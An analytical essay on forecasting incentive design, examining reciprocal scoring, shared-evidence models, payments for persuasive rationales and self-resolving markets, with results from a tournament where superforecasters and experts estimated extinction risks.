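Suppose the state is C. Both players know that the answer is yes. But the first player thinks B is more likely than C, by 58% to 42%, and in B an honest second player would say no, because she would think A slightly more likely than B. So the first player does best to say no. The first player would also say no in A, so she always says no. The second player can work this out and always says no too. Two people who had never looked at the evidence would have been right more often if they had both said yes, because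 yes was 60% likely from the start.

This failure can occur when the question asks for the most likely answer or for a median. Waggoner and Chen show that when the question asks for an average and the reward falls with the squared distance between the answers, the same back-and-forth reasoning always leads to the answer that common knowledge supports. The COVID-19 exercise used squared distances, so it was closer to this second case.

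Waggoner and Chen also prove that if the organiser cannot check the answers and assumes nothing about who knows what, no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium based on more than common knowledge. Defenders of reciprocal scoring must therefore make assumptions about what forecasters know. The 2021 model assumes forecasters have no evidence in common.

### Adding evidence that everyone has seen

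To relax that assumption, we can give every forecaster a second signal, *y*, such as a famous report that they have all read and know the others have read. Each signal equals the true value θ plus an independent, normally distributed error, and its precision is 1 divided by the variance of that error. The private signal θᵢ has precision β (the effort *e* in the 2021 model), and the shared signal has precision γ. As before, α measures how much a forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching the average forecast.

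Her best estimate of the truth weights each signal by its precision:

E[θ] = (βθᵢ + γ*y*) / (β + γ)

Suppose all the other forecasters put weight *w* on their private signals and 1 − *w* on the shared one. There are very many of them, so their private errors cancel and their average forecast is *w*θ + (1 − *w*)*y*. She knows *y* but not θ, so she expects this average to be *w*E[θ] + (1 − *w*)*y*. Her best forecast is still a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say:

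*f* = [αE[θ] + π(*w*E[θ] + (1 − *w*)*y*)] / (α + π)

Her private signal affects *f* only through E[θ], so its weight in her forecast is

(α + π*w*) / (α + π) · β / (β + γ)

In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so this expression must equal *w*. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = αβ / (αβ + (α + π)γ)

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derived this result in different notation to study financial markets and central banks, and proved that the equilibrium is unique. Without a shared signal, γ is 0 and *w* is 1, which is the honest outcome in the 2021 model. Without a prize, *w* is β / (β + γ), the weight an honest forecaster would choose. When there is shared evidence, any prize for matching others pushes the weight on private evidence below that level.

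With α = β = γ = 1, the formula becomes *w* = 1 / (2 + π), so the weight on private evidence is 1/2 with no prize and 1/5 with a prize of 3. Suppose the famous report's estimate of pandemic deaths is 100 million, and a forecaster's own equally reliable modelling gives 500 million. Her own best estimate is 300 million. With a prize of 3, she expects the others to average 140 million, so she submits 180 million.

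Adding more forecasters would not cancel the report's error, because they have all read the report. The crowd's average contains half of that error with no prize and four fifths of it with a prize of 3.

Morris and Shin conclude that better public information can leave people worse off. With α and β kept at 1 and the prize at 3, the average squared error of an individual forecast is 1 when there is no report. Suppose everyone then receives a poor report, with one eighth of the precision of their own research. A forecaster who cared only about the truth could use it to reduce her error to 0.89. Forecasters who are also trying to match each other rely on it too much, and their error rises to 1.33.

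The prize was supposed to improve forecasts by increasing effort, but shared evidence weakens that effect too. Repeating the 2021 model's effort calculation with both signals gives an equilibrium effort of √(1 + π) − (1 + π)γ when α = 1 and each unit of precision lowers the payoff by one unit. With weak shared evidence (γ = 0.1), a prize of 3 raises effort from 0.9 to 1.6. With stronger shared evidence (γ = 0.4), the same prize lowers effort from 0.6 to 0.4. When everyone relies on the report, a forecaster can predict the others by reading it, so she gains less from doing her own research.

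### What a new argument is worth

In this model, private research still improves a forecaster's score, because other people's research also leads them towards the truth, but an argument that nobody else has found does not. Suppose an XPT participant discovers a flaw in a standard argument about AI that should halve a careful reader's estimate of extinction risk. The AI experts have not heard about the flaw, and their median is 3%. She predicts their median perfectly if she ignores her discovery and says 3%, but misses by 1.5 percentage points if she assumes they have found the flaw too and says 1.5%.

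Astral Codex Ten suggests that discouraging the use of secret knowledge is like banning insider trading, which people usually consider good. But that ban protects other traders from losing money to the insider, whereas a tournament organiser wants to learn what the insider knows.

The standard reply is that large teams spread private information, and it has some force. If a participant explains the flaw on a message board that the whole target group reads, it becomes common knowledge, and forecasters have a reason to take it into account. But the argument must still persuade enough people to move the median, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that beliefs converged only minimally over the course of the XPT. A forecaster who expected her colleagues to hear a good argument and ignore it would often have been right, and would have scored well for predicting their reaction.

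People can agree without combining what they know. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) studied two experts who exchange messages until their estimates nearly match. They show that if the experts' signals are substitutes, meaning that each extra piece of evidence adds less than the one before, the agreed estimate is close to the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence. Otherwise it can be far off. Suppose two coins are tossed, each expert sees a different one, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, although together they could answer with certainty. Some arguments about extinction may work like this. A claim about how AI systems learn might change nobody's mind until someone combines it with a claim about how companies will use them.

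Knowing a group's habits can substantially improve a forecaster's reciprocal score. In the anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, five of the 19 respondents said they had thought they could identify patterns in how forecasters would respond. The XPT had such patterns. Someone who knew the superforecasters' medians could have predicted many of the experts' medians by multiplying by seven, without knowing anything about AI or nuclear weapons. This gives 2.7% for extinction caused by AI (the experts' median was 3%), 0.49% for extinction caused by nuclear war (0.5%), and 7% for extinction from any cause (6%).

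Such a rule is easy to find with hindsight, though, and this one fails on other questions. It predicts that the experts would put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 63%, but their median was 20%, and it overestimates their figure for natural extinction by a factor of seven. To know when to use it, a participant would have to know what the two groups disagreed about.

Defenders add that forecasters must understand an opposing camp's arguments to predict its forecasts. Karger and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China. They argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would predict. The proposal assumes that each school has part of the truth, so forecasters should master all four before forming their own view. A participant who had to use the AI experts' written arguments to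 predict their forecasts would learn a good deal about those arguments.

But understanding an argument is different from judging whether it is right. An atheist who studies theology may learn to predict exactly what bishops will say about miracles without learning anything about whether miracles happen. Similarly, reciprocal scoring gives a superforecaster a reason to find out why AI experts are worried, but no further reward for working out whether they should be.

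### Predicting people who know more than you

The strongest evidence for reciprocal scoring is the 2021 online experiment, in which people paid to match superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid to predict outcomes. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, questions whether this experiment tested reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring is supposed to have two groups predict each other, but these participants predicted a panel they had good reason to think was much more accurate than they were. If you believe a panel is nearly always right, the best way to match it is to try to be right yourself. You have less reason to do so when the other group is no better than your own.

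The experiment's results fit this objection. If the people paid to match the superforecasters had been good at predicting their forecasts, they should have come closer to those forecasts than the people paid to predict outcomes. On seven of the ten questions, the outcome-paid group's median forecast was closer. For the temperature in New York, the superforecasters' median was 82 degrees, the outcome-paid group's was 77 and the matching group's was 76. The matching group apparently knew little about the superforecasters except that they were accurate, so its members tried to predict the temperature, as everyone else did. XPT participants knew much more about the people they were predicting.

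Participants were told that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, which weakens the objection a little. Lehmann states that they were not told how the superforecasters would be scored, but the instructions that Karger and colleagues reproduce in an appendix show that they were. The participants therefore thought they were predicting people who were also trying to match other forecasters, and they still forecast about as accurately as the outcome-paid group. But the same screen also told them that accuracy was the best way to win.

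That advice may itself have had an effect. Lehmann finds that telling people honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how the payment works, reliably improves answers, and calls this the "intimidation method". In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. A third group, which also answered hypothetically but had been told that truthful answers would pay best, said 47%. The 2021 experiment explained its scoring in general terms, so it was not purely the intimidation method, but nobody can separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the advice.

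There is less evidence about people predicting their equals. In the box-office study by Court and colleagues, participants earned more if they came closer to the median of one another's forecasts. Lehmann notes that the same people were much more accurate on another set of questions that researchers scored against outcomes, but those questions may have been easier. By contrast, Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that, for forecasts of improbable events, scoring people against a combination of other people's reports improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. This is encouraging for reciprocal scoring, although a combined estimate that people trust more than their own judgment has some of the same advantage as a panel of superforecasters.

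### How the XPT compares with the theory

The formal arguments on both sides assume that people interpret evidence from a common starting point. In the 2021 model, forecasters begin with no opinion about the answer. Waggoner and Chen allow them to begin with opinions, but everyone must begin with the same ones. The XPT's two camps apparently began with different opinions and kept them. Frongillo and colleagues cite an earlier result that how much two ideally rational experts must tell each other to roughly agree does not depend on how much each knows. That result also assumes a common starting point, so it may not apply to the two camps.

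Suppose the superforecasters start with a view *y*ₛ and the experts with *y*ₑ. If both groups put an honest weight *k* on their own evidence, their medians will be *k*θ + (1 − *k*)*y*ₛ and *k*θ + (1 − *k*)*y*ₑ. The gap between them is (1 − *k*)(*y*ₑ − *y*ₛ), which doesn't depend on the true risk of extinction, θ. A participant who discovered θ could better predict the overall level of the two medians, but not the gap between them. To predict the gap, a participant had to know about the forecasters in each group. On AI extinction, the gap was 2.62 percentage points, most of the experts' median of 3%.

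The theory also assumes that forecasters cannot communicate with the target group. The XPT's merged teams helped people share private evidence and understand each other's reasons, and gave good arguments a chance to spread. But if participants could still revise their predictions after the merger, someone who had spent weeks arguing with AI experts could predict the experts' forecasts without doing any more research on AI.

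In one respect the XPT improved on the theory. In the 2021 design, the forecaster who believed 300 million had to write 180 million to get the best result. The XPT's separate forecasts remove that pressure. She could write 300 million as her own forecast and, if the others also gave honest forecasts, predict an average of 200 million for them. (There is a tiny exception. Participants also predicted their own group's median, and unless the institute left out each person's own forecast when calculating it, someone near the middle of a group of 30 AI experts could have nudged the median towards her prediction.)

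Her own forecast still earns nothing directly, and the defence that the same research improves both numbers is weaker when people share evidence. Her expected loss, before the cost of effort, is then

(α + π*k*²) / (β + γ), where *k* = β / (β + γ)

Only a fraction *k* of any change in θ shows up in the others' average. Because the loss is squared, a prize for predicting that average encourages research *k*² times as much as an equal prize for accuracy. With α = β = γ = 1, *k*² is 1/4, so a prize of 3 for predicting the average encourages research as much as a prize of 0.75 for accuracy.

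Waggoner and Chen mention a simple alternative to these payment rules, which is to ask people for the truth and pay them a fixed amount. The XPT treated participants' own long-run forecasts in much this way. Some evidence suggests that a flat fee keeps people honest. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who paid players according to how their reports compared with those of other players. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while a control group on a flat fee told the truth more often. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no work. A careful forecast of extinction risk takes a lot of work, and a flat fee gives people no reason to do it.

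Other methods are designed to reward the private answer as well. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, much as they did in the XPT, but the payment depends on both. The institute could not simply have adopted it. According to Lehmann, the original version works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, needs many respondents, and is very hard to explain to them. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs.

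## The case for paying for arguments directly

The Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring both pay people for numbers. Readers need the AI experts' reasons to understand why their median was 3%, but Dana earned her perfect reciprocal score with a blank rationale. On a third view of the XPT, reciprocal scoring pays for forecasts, and an organiser who also wants good arguments has to pay for them separately.

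The inventors of reciprocal scoring accept much of this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that earlier government-funded tournaments did not look at the quality of explanations, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that a forecaster can be right with a bad theory, or wrong with a theory that correctly identifies the main causes. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how good someone's reasons are.

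### Two ways to score an explanation

One of their ideas extends reciprocal scoring to explanations. Each team predicts how insightful the other team will find an explanation. The organisers can score these predictions within days because they only have to ask the other team. If that team rates an explanation 7 out of 10, a forecaster who predicted 8 is off by one point.

Forecasters would learn which explanations impress other people, but this has the same problem as Keynes's newspaper competition, with explanations in place of faces. If forecasters know that the other team admires long answers full of citations, they can predict that team's ratings without considering whether the answers are right.

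The more ambitious idea is a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", in which each team nominates explanations that it hopes will improve the other team's forecasts. The organisers score an explanation by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader's forecast is *p* before reading and *p* + Δ afterwards, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, the explanation earns

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²

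averaged over all its readers.

One XPT question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached that level in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. An expert's explanation that moved a superforecaster from 2.3% to 8.6% would have earned 0.977² − 0.914², or about 0.12. An equally persuasive explanation that moved an expert from 8.6% to 2.3% would have earned −0.12.

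The measure also discourages exaggeration. Suppose an author believes the right probability is 30%, and her reader starts at 10%. She expects to earn 0.2² = 0.04 if she brings him to 30%. If she exaggerates the risk and he moves to 50%, she expects to earn nothing, because he is now as far above her estimate as he was below it. A prize for moving readers as far as possible would pay her more for bringing him to 50% than to 30%.

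Tetlock and his co-authors wanted incentives for readers too, so that teams would have as much to lose from rejecting a good explanation as from accepting a bad one. Otherwise, a team competing to be more persuasive than the other can protect itself by refusing to change its forecasts. Rewarding accuracy discourages this. They also recommended repeating the exercise once the outcomes are known, when each team would have to explain its own errors and the other team's.

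### Scoring explanations without an outcome

For extinction by 2100, this measure has the same flaw as the Brier score, since the organisers could pay authors only if humanity survived and *y* was 0. An explanation would then earn *p*² − (*p* + Δ)², which is positive if readers lowered their forecasts and negative if they raised them, whether or not the explanation was well founded.

An organiser therefore needs another way to define a better forecast, such as logical consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction caused by AI a 0.5% chance and extinction from any cause a 0.4% chance. These forecasts are inconsistent because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI. If someone points this out and she changes both to 0.45%, her total Brier score improves whatever happens. The 2022 proposal includes logical coherence among its benchmarks for testing opinion-based measures.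 However, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% could each belong to a consistent set of forecasts, so this test cannot settle the tournament's largest disagreement.

Organisers could also check arguments against questions that resolve sooner. If an argument for high risk implies that AI will pass certain tests by 2030, they can check whether it does. But *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) reports that the two groups agreed on many of the XPT's short-run questions, even though they disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. An explanation could have improved everyone's short-run forecasts without helping them decide which group was right about extinction.

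Another option is to use outside judges, as Karger and colleagues suggested in 2021. Judges would reward features of the argument itself, and could catch a false statistic or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But they know no more about 2100 than the participants do. When two competent rationales give different weight to the history of past technologies, a judge's marks may mostly reflect the judge's own opinion.

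### What the XPT's organisers rewarded

The organisers recruited participants for a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", which suggests that they followed the 2022 proposal. Their stated aim was similar. Hadshar describes a process meant to encourage "persuasive rationales that boosted the predictive accuracy of others' forecasts", and the abstract of Karger's working paper lists explanations, persuasion and updating among the things the tournament incentivised.

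The rule for awarding the prizes is harder to establish than their aim. Neither Hadshar nor the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement names the judges or gives their criteria. They also leave open whether the prizes went to individuals or teams, and whether a rationale had to change anyone's forecast, let alone improve it. The announcement mentions monetary incentives for persuading others, which suggests that persuasion counted, but it does not explain how the institute measured it.

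Different rules would have given participants reason to write differently. A judge who valued clarity might prefer a fair summary of both sides, while a prize for changing forecasts would favour someone who argued for one side. A team prize would let some members leave the writing to others. The team summaries that Hadshar describes set out both sides. On how fast AI would advance, for example, they include the arguments that further progress may need new breakthroughs and that recent progress had beaten predictions. But the institute had asked teams to summarise their members' main arguments, so the summaries are weak evidence of what won prizes.

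The XPT differed more clearly from the 2022 proposal in its incentives for readers. The proposal would have made it costly for them to ignore a good explanation. In the XPT, authors had some financial reason to persuade, but participants' own long-run forecasts were unpaid, so readers' only financial reason to consider an explanation was to learn what others would say.

### Few minds changed

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had expected debate to bring forecasts together. According to Morris, participants disagreed about AI-caused extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants, despite the prizes for persuading others. Its accounts describe no comparison group that debated without prizes, so the prizes may have had a small effect or none.

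The result also doesn't show that the arguments were bad. Participants may have ignored good arguments, or accepted them without changing their forecasts much. A survey after the tournament gives some support to the second possibility. Hadshar reports that it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. In the tournament, the same superforecasters had given a median forecast of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction, and the experts 2%.

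The comparison is rough because the definitions of extinction differed slightly. But an expert who completely convinced the superforecasters that such AI was coming would apparently have raised their median only to about 1%. That is still below the experts' unconditional forecast, and a sixth of the forecast from experts who made the same assumption. To close the gap, the expert would also have had to persuade the superforecasters separately about what happens after such AI arrives.

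Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement give more practical explanations. The one who remembered waiting over a week for replies also found most other people's notes hard to read and thought they were often written hastily. Writing clear notes took effort, everything took longer than expected, and this person's motivation kept falling. The team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

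Another participant had enjoyed many conversations in which both people changed their beliefs, but could not recall one in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third thought fading effort had contributed, since superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when the rules no longer required anyone to post. The same person thought biases in both groups mattered more, and wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn.

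Only a few of the 169 participants volunteered these recollections, and they wrote them after learning that few minds had changed. They agree that the debate was hard work, but their accounts can't show how much difference a better format would have made. Money helped at least one of them to continue, as a reward for performing well and "for just keeping at it", which is a reason to finish the tournament but not necessarily to write a better argument.

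A later project tested the idea that people had not engaged enough. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it brought together 22 people, in a concerned group that put AI risk by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other's views. This is evidence against poor engagement as the main explanation, although the groups began much further apart than the XPT's two medians and may have been unusually hard to persuade.

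The participants also looked for near-term evidence that might change their minds. One candidate was an independent evaluator finding that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. The expected increase in their forecast was therefore less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a prize for identifying decisive evidence would have had little to reward.

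### Nobody has published a comparison of rationales and scores

A separate prize for arguments would be less necessary if people with high reciprocal scores also wrote better rationales. The Forecasting Research Institute could study this using the participants' written reasoning. In September 2023, Morris described plans to find out which kinds of argument went with accurate forecasts, and whether optimists or pessimists gave more convincing reasons. The institute's later summary of the 38 resolved questions compares the accuracy of groups and individuals but includes no measure of rationale quality. None of these accounts compares rationale quality with reciprocal scores.

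Researchers could now apply the 2022 measure to the resolved questions, if the records show who read which rationale and when those readers changed their forecasts. Few people changed their minds, so there may be few cases to study. And an author who was good at explaining AI benchmarks might not be good at explaining extinction.

Outside reviewers have not obviously filled the gap. The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). In a later comment under the institute's announcement, The Unjournal said the evaluators' major suggestions included further statistical metrics and inference. The comment did not mention incentives.

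### A market that ends at random

If no outcome is available, an organiser could instead pay people for information that changes other people's later forecasts. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a way to do this. An ordinary prediction market pays people for moving its forecast closer to the outcome. This design uses the last participant's forecast in place of the outcome.

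1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own evidence, and gives one probability.
2. After each forecast, the organiser ends the market with some fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last few participants receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final forecast.

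If the previous forecast was *q*′, a participant changes it to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, her payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′))

multiplied by whatever sum the organiser chooses.

In the earlier example, a participant discovers a flaw that should halve a careful reader's estimate of extinction risk. The market stands at 3% when she arrives, and she changes it to 1.5%. Four more people take part before the market ends. The last two receive the flat fee, and the organiser multiplies the payments by $10,000.

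| Participant | Forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First, who found the flaw | 1.5% | $47 |
| Second | 2.5% | −$24 |
| Third | 2% | $17 |
| Fourth | 1.6% | Flat fee |
| Fifth and last | 1.5% | Flat fee |

The second participant loses money because he moved the forecast away from where it ended. The third gains by moving it part of the way back. If the first participant had ignored the flaw and repeated 3%, both logarithms in her payment would have been zero, so she would have earned nothing. This makes lazy agreement much less appealing, because a group earns nothing by copying the opening forecast.

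She does take a risk by using her discovery. If the later participants had dismissed it and finished at 3%, she would have lost $59. She makes money only if the final forecast is below about 2.2%.

In the theory, she can expect to gain. If later participants believe her forecast and combine it with their own evidence, their forecasts may end up above or below 1.5%, but she has no reason to expect one more than the other. Her best estimate of the final forecast is therefore her own honest forecast. Reciprocal scoring lacks this property because the people she predicts may never have seen her evidence.

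However, later participants see her forecast, so she might try to mislead them. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree can pay more than two uncertain ones that match exactly, so she may gain by exaggerating to pull the final forecast towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough people with independent evidence come after anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast. Their evidence outweighs the exaggeration.

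The number of later participants required can be large. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a condition under which a simpler payment, based only on closeness to the final forecast, makes honesty a participant's best policy. If a yes-or-no question starts at 50% and each person has one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, 14 later participants are enough to meet the condition. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the condition requires 40. The XPT had about 30 AI experts, and evidence about extinction is probably weaker than either kind of clue.

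### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

The organiser of such a market does not examine arguments. If the supposed flaw were a clever mistake that fooled everyone who came later, the forecast would still end at 1.5%, and the participant who claimed to find the flaw would still earn $47. Later participants' independent evidence protects against such mistakes. If that evidence leads them back to 3%, she loses $59. The market therefore rewards sound arguments over merely persuasive ones only when later participants can tell the difference and try to.

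Srinivasan and colleagues assume that people's evidence is independent once we take the truth into account. A popular fallacy violates this assumption because it misleads many people in the same way. The assumption also rules out arguments that work only in combination, like the two coins that are uninformative until someone sees both. Someone who contributed half of such an argument would have no reason to move the forecast and would earn nothing for their half.

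They also assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs, which the XPT's participants apparently did not. Suppose the woman who found the flaw moves the market from 3% to 1.5%, and the last participant then ignores everyone else's forecasts. She earns $127 if that person is a superforecaster who says 0.38%, but loses $59 if it is an AI expert who says 3%, even though her argument is the same in both cases.

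Paying the last participants a flat fee removes any reason for them to lie, but gives them no financial reason to check the arguments, even though everyone else's pay depends on their work. The XPT's unpaid target forecasts had the same weakness.

The case for the market is mathematical, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of related payment methods have been limited, with mixed results. In a group as hard to persuade as the XPT's forecasters, someone with a sound but unfamiliar argument could expect to lose money by acting on it, so she would again do better to leave it out of her forecast.

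## How well superforecasters and experts predicted each other

In theory, a participant could earn a high reciprocal score by studying either the risks or the other forecasters, and the XPT's results give some evidence about which mattered more. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher overall because they predicted superforecasters more accurately. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

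| | Predicting superforecasters | Predicting experts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | More accurate | About equal |
| Experts | Less accurate | About equal |

Neither Hadshar nor the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the size of the superforecasters' lead or breaks the scores down by risk area. They also leave out the direction of the errors, so it is unclear whether experts overestimated or underestimated how worried superforecasters were.

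"About equal" may also hide a real difference in skill, because the experts' medians were harder for everyone to predict. The AI experts' medians came from about 30 people, and the nuclear experts' from about ten. The random error in a median shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so if opinions are equally spread out in both groups, a median of ten experts has about three times the random error of a median of 88 superforecasters. Nobody can predict that error, and it makes differences in skill harder to detect.

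### Experts had no home advantage

Superforecasters predicted superforecasters' forecasts better than experts did, but experts were no better than superforecasters at predicting experts' forecasts.

Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have done well because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he recruited superforecasters partly through a forum where they plan what to do next. In the tournament's second stage they worked only with other superforecasters, and about four in five stayed to the end, so they mostly got to know the people whose median was used for scoring.

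Many experts also had links to one community, effective altruism, but they came from several fields. On AI questions, participants had to predict the forecasts of the AI experts, who made up about 30 of the tournament's 80 experts, so about 50 experts were predicting specialists in a field other than their own. On nuclear questions, about 70 were. The second-stage teams mixed experts from all the fields, so an AI expert had teammates whose AI forecasts didn't count towards the AI experts' median.

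The table's comparison is uneven because superforecasters predicting superforecasters were always predicting their own group, while experts predicting experts usually weren't. A fairer test would check whether AI experts beat superforecasters at predicting AI experts, but Hadshar doesn't report that comparison.

Even the AI experts had to predict the forecasts of the particular people who had signed up. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. A researcher who knew the field well could therefore have overestimated how worried the participating experts were. Superforecasters had a similar problem. Three of them told Karger they wouldn't take part in a tournament about risks they considered negligible, but those who did take part could find out from their teammates how worried the others were.

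Experts' opinions were also easier to look up. According to Karger, the XPT experts' extinction forecasts were roughly in line with earlier expert estimates, whereas nobody had previously collected superforecasters' views. Hadshar lists several earlier estimates for AI, including 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and 5% from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A participant who copied the 5% as a prediction for both groups would have overestimated the AI experts' median of 3% by two percentage points, but the guess would have been 13 times the superforecasters' median.

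Anyone could read what experts thought, but superforecasters had much better access than experts did to what other superforecasters thought. This difference explains both columns of the table. A general talent for predicting people doesn't explain them, because it should also have helped superforecasters predict experts. General forecasting skill is a doubtful explanation too, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-run questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored.

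### High scorers were less worried

Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. Superforecasters scored higher than experts and gave lower risk estimates, which would explain some of this pattern in the combined data. But Hadshar reports the same pattern within each group, so the difference between the groups can't be the whole explanation.

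According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the best predictors gave lower estimates for risks from all sources. The results for different risks are not independent evidence, however, because forecasts were highly correlated across topics. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear weapons, so one general difference in outlook could produce the link for every risk.

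Hadshar gives no correlation coefficient but compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group. The table shows the medians of their own forecasts for AI. The best-scoring fifths contained 16 superforecasters and only five AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
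| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring superforecasters gave a probability of extinction by 2100 that was less than a quarter of their group's median, and the best-scoring AI experts gave one that was less than a twelfth of their own group's median.

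The difference was much smaller for catastrophe, especially among superforecasters. High scorers in that group thought AI was nearly as likely as their colleagues did to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to kill almost everyone. The extinction median for all superforecasters is 18% of their catastrophe median, and for the high scorers it is 5%. Among AI experts the figure falls from 25% to 8%. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

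Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 0.24% median is a single expert's answer, the middle one of the five. If we treat the five as a random sample of AI experts who would score this well, there is a 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, chance that all five forecasts fall on the same side of the median for all such experts. A 94% confidence interval for that median therefore has to run from the lowest of the five forecasts to the highest, and Hadshar reports neither. For the 16 superforecasters, the range of the middle eight forecasts gives nearly the same confidence.

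Hadshar argues that readers should give more weight to high scorers' forecasts if good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy, which the post calls plausible but unproven. A reader who relied entirely on the high-scoring experts would lower the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI from 3% to 0.24%, based on the forecasts of only five people.

### Good judgment, or practice with small numbers

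The most flattering explanation is that high scorers have better judgment. On this view, they understand the evidence well enough to see that extinction is unlikely and to predict what other informed people will make of it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* meant reciprocal scoring to measure this kind of skill.

A narrower skill, handling small probabilities, could produce the same pattern. Most people rarely have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from a chance of 1 in 10,000, and their answers can depend heavily on how familiar they are with such numbers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. The institute then showed the same people a list of eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. Their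 median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower, although nobody had given them a new argument about AI.

The second answer isn't necessarily better. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities in a follow-up, it found that several people were simply choosing the lowest number listed. But the experiment shows that people can change their forecasts greatly without changing their minds about the subject.

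An XPT participant who is comfortable with small probabilities might see that 1% is a high figure for extinction and forecast 0.1% herself. She might also realise that others used to such numbers will forecast well below 1%, and so predict the superforecasters' median fairly accurately. Her skill with numbers would then have lowered her own estimate and improved her reciprocal score, even if she knew no more about AI than anyone else.

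Hadshar's figures fit this explanation quite well. If high scorers were simply more willing to use very small numbers, they should differ from their colleagues most on the least likely outcomes. In five of the six comparisons, they differed by a larger factor on extinction than on catastrophe. The exception is the superforecasters' 2030 forecasts, where the high scorers' extinction median was the same as the group's.

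The institute had not tried the list of rare events on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect far smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still explain a fourfold or twelvefold difference.

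### Assuming that other people agree

People tend to overestimate how much others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. In the XPT, this tendency would have hurt some participants' scores more than others'. A superforecaster with typical views who assumed that everyone agreed with her would still have predicted the superforecasters' median very well.

This explains why superforecasters were good at predicting superforecasters. But AI experts who assumed that others agreed with them should also have been good at predicting AI experts. Perhaps they were, but the other 50 experts' predictions obscured it.

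The best-scoring participants' own forecasts of AI extinction also suggest that not everyone simply assumed others agreed with them. If everyone had used their own forecast to predict both groups' medians, 0.38% and 3%, those with forecasts between the two would have scored best, because anyone outside that range could have got closer to both medians by moving toward it. But the high scorers' own medians were 0.088% and 0.24%, both below the range.

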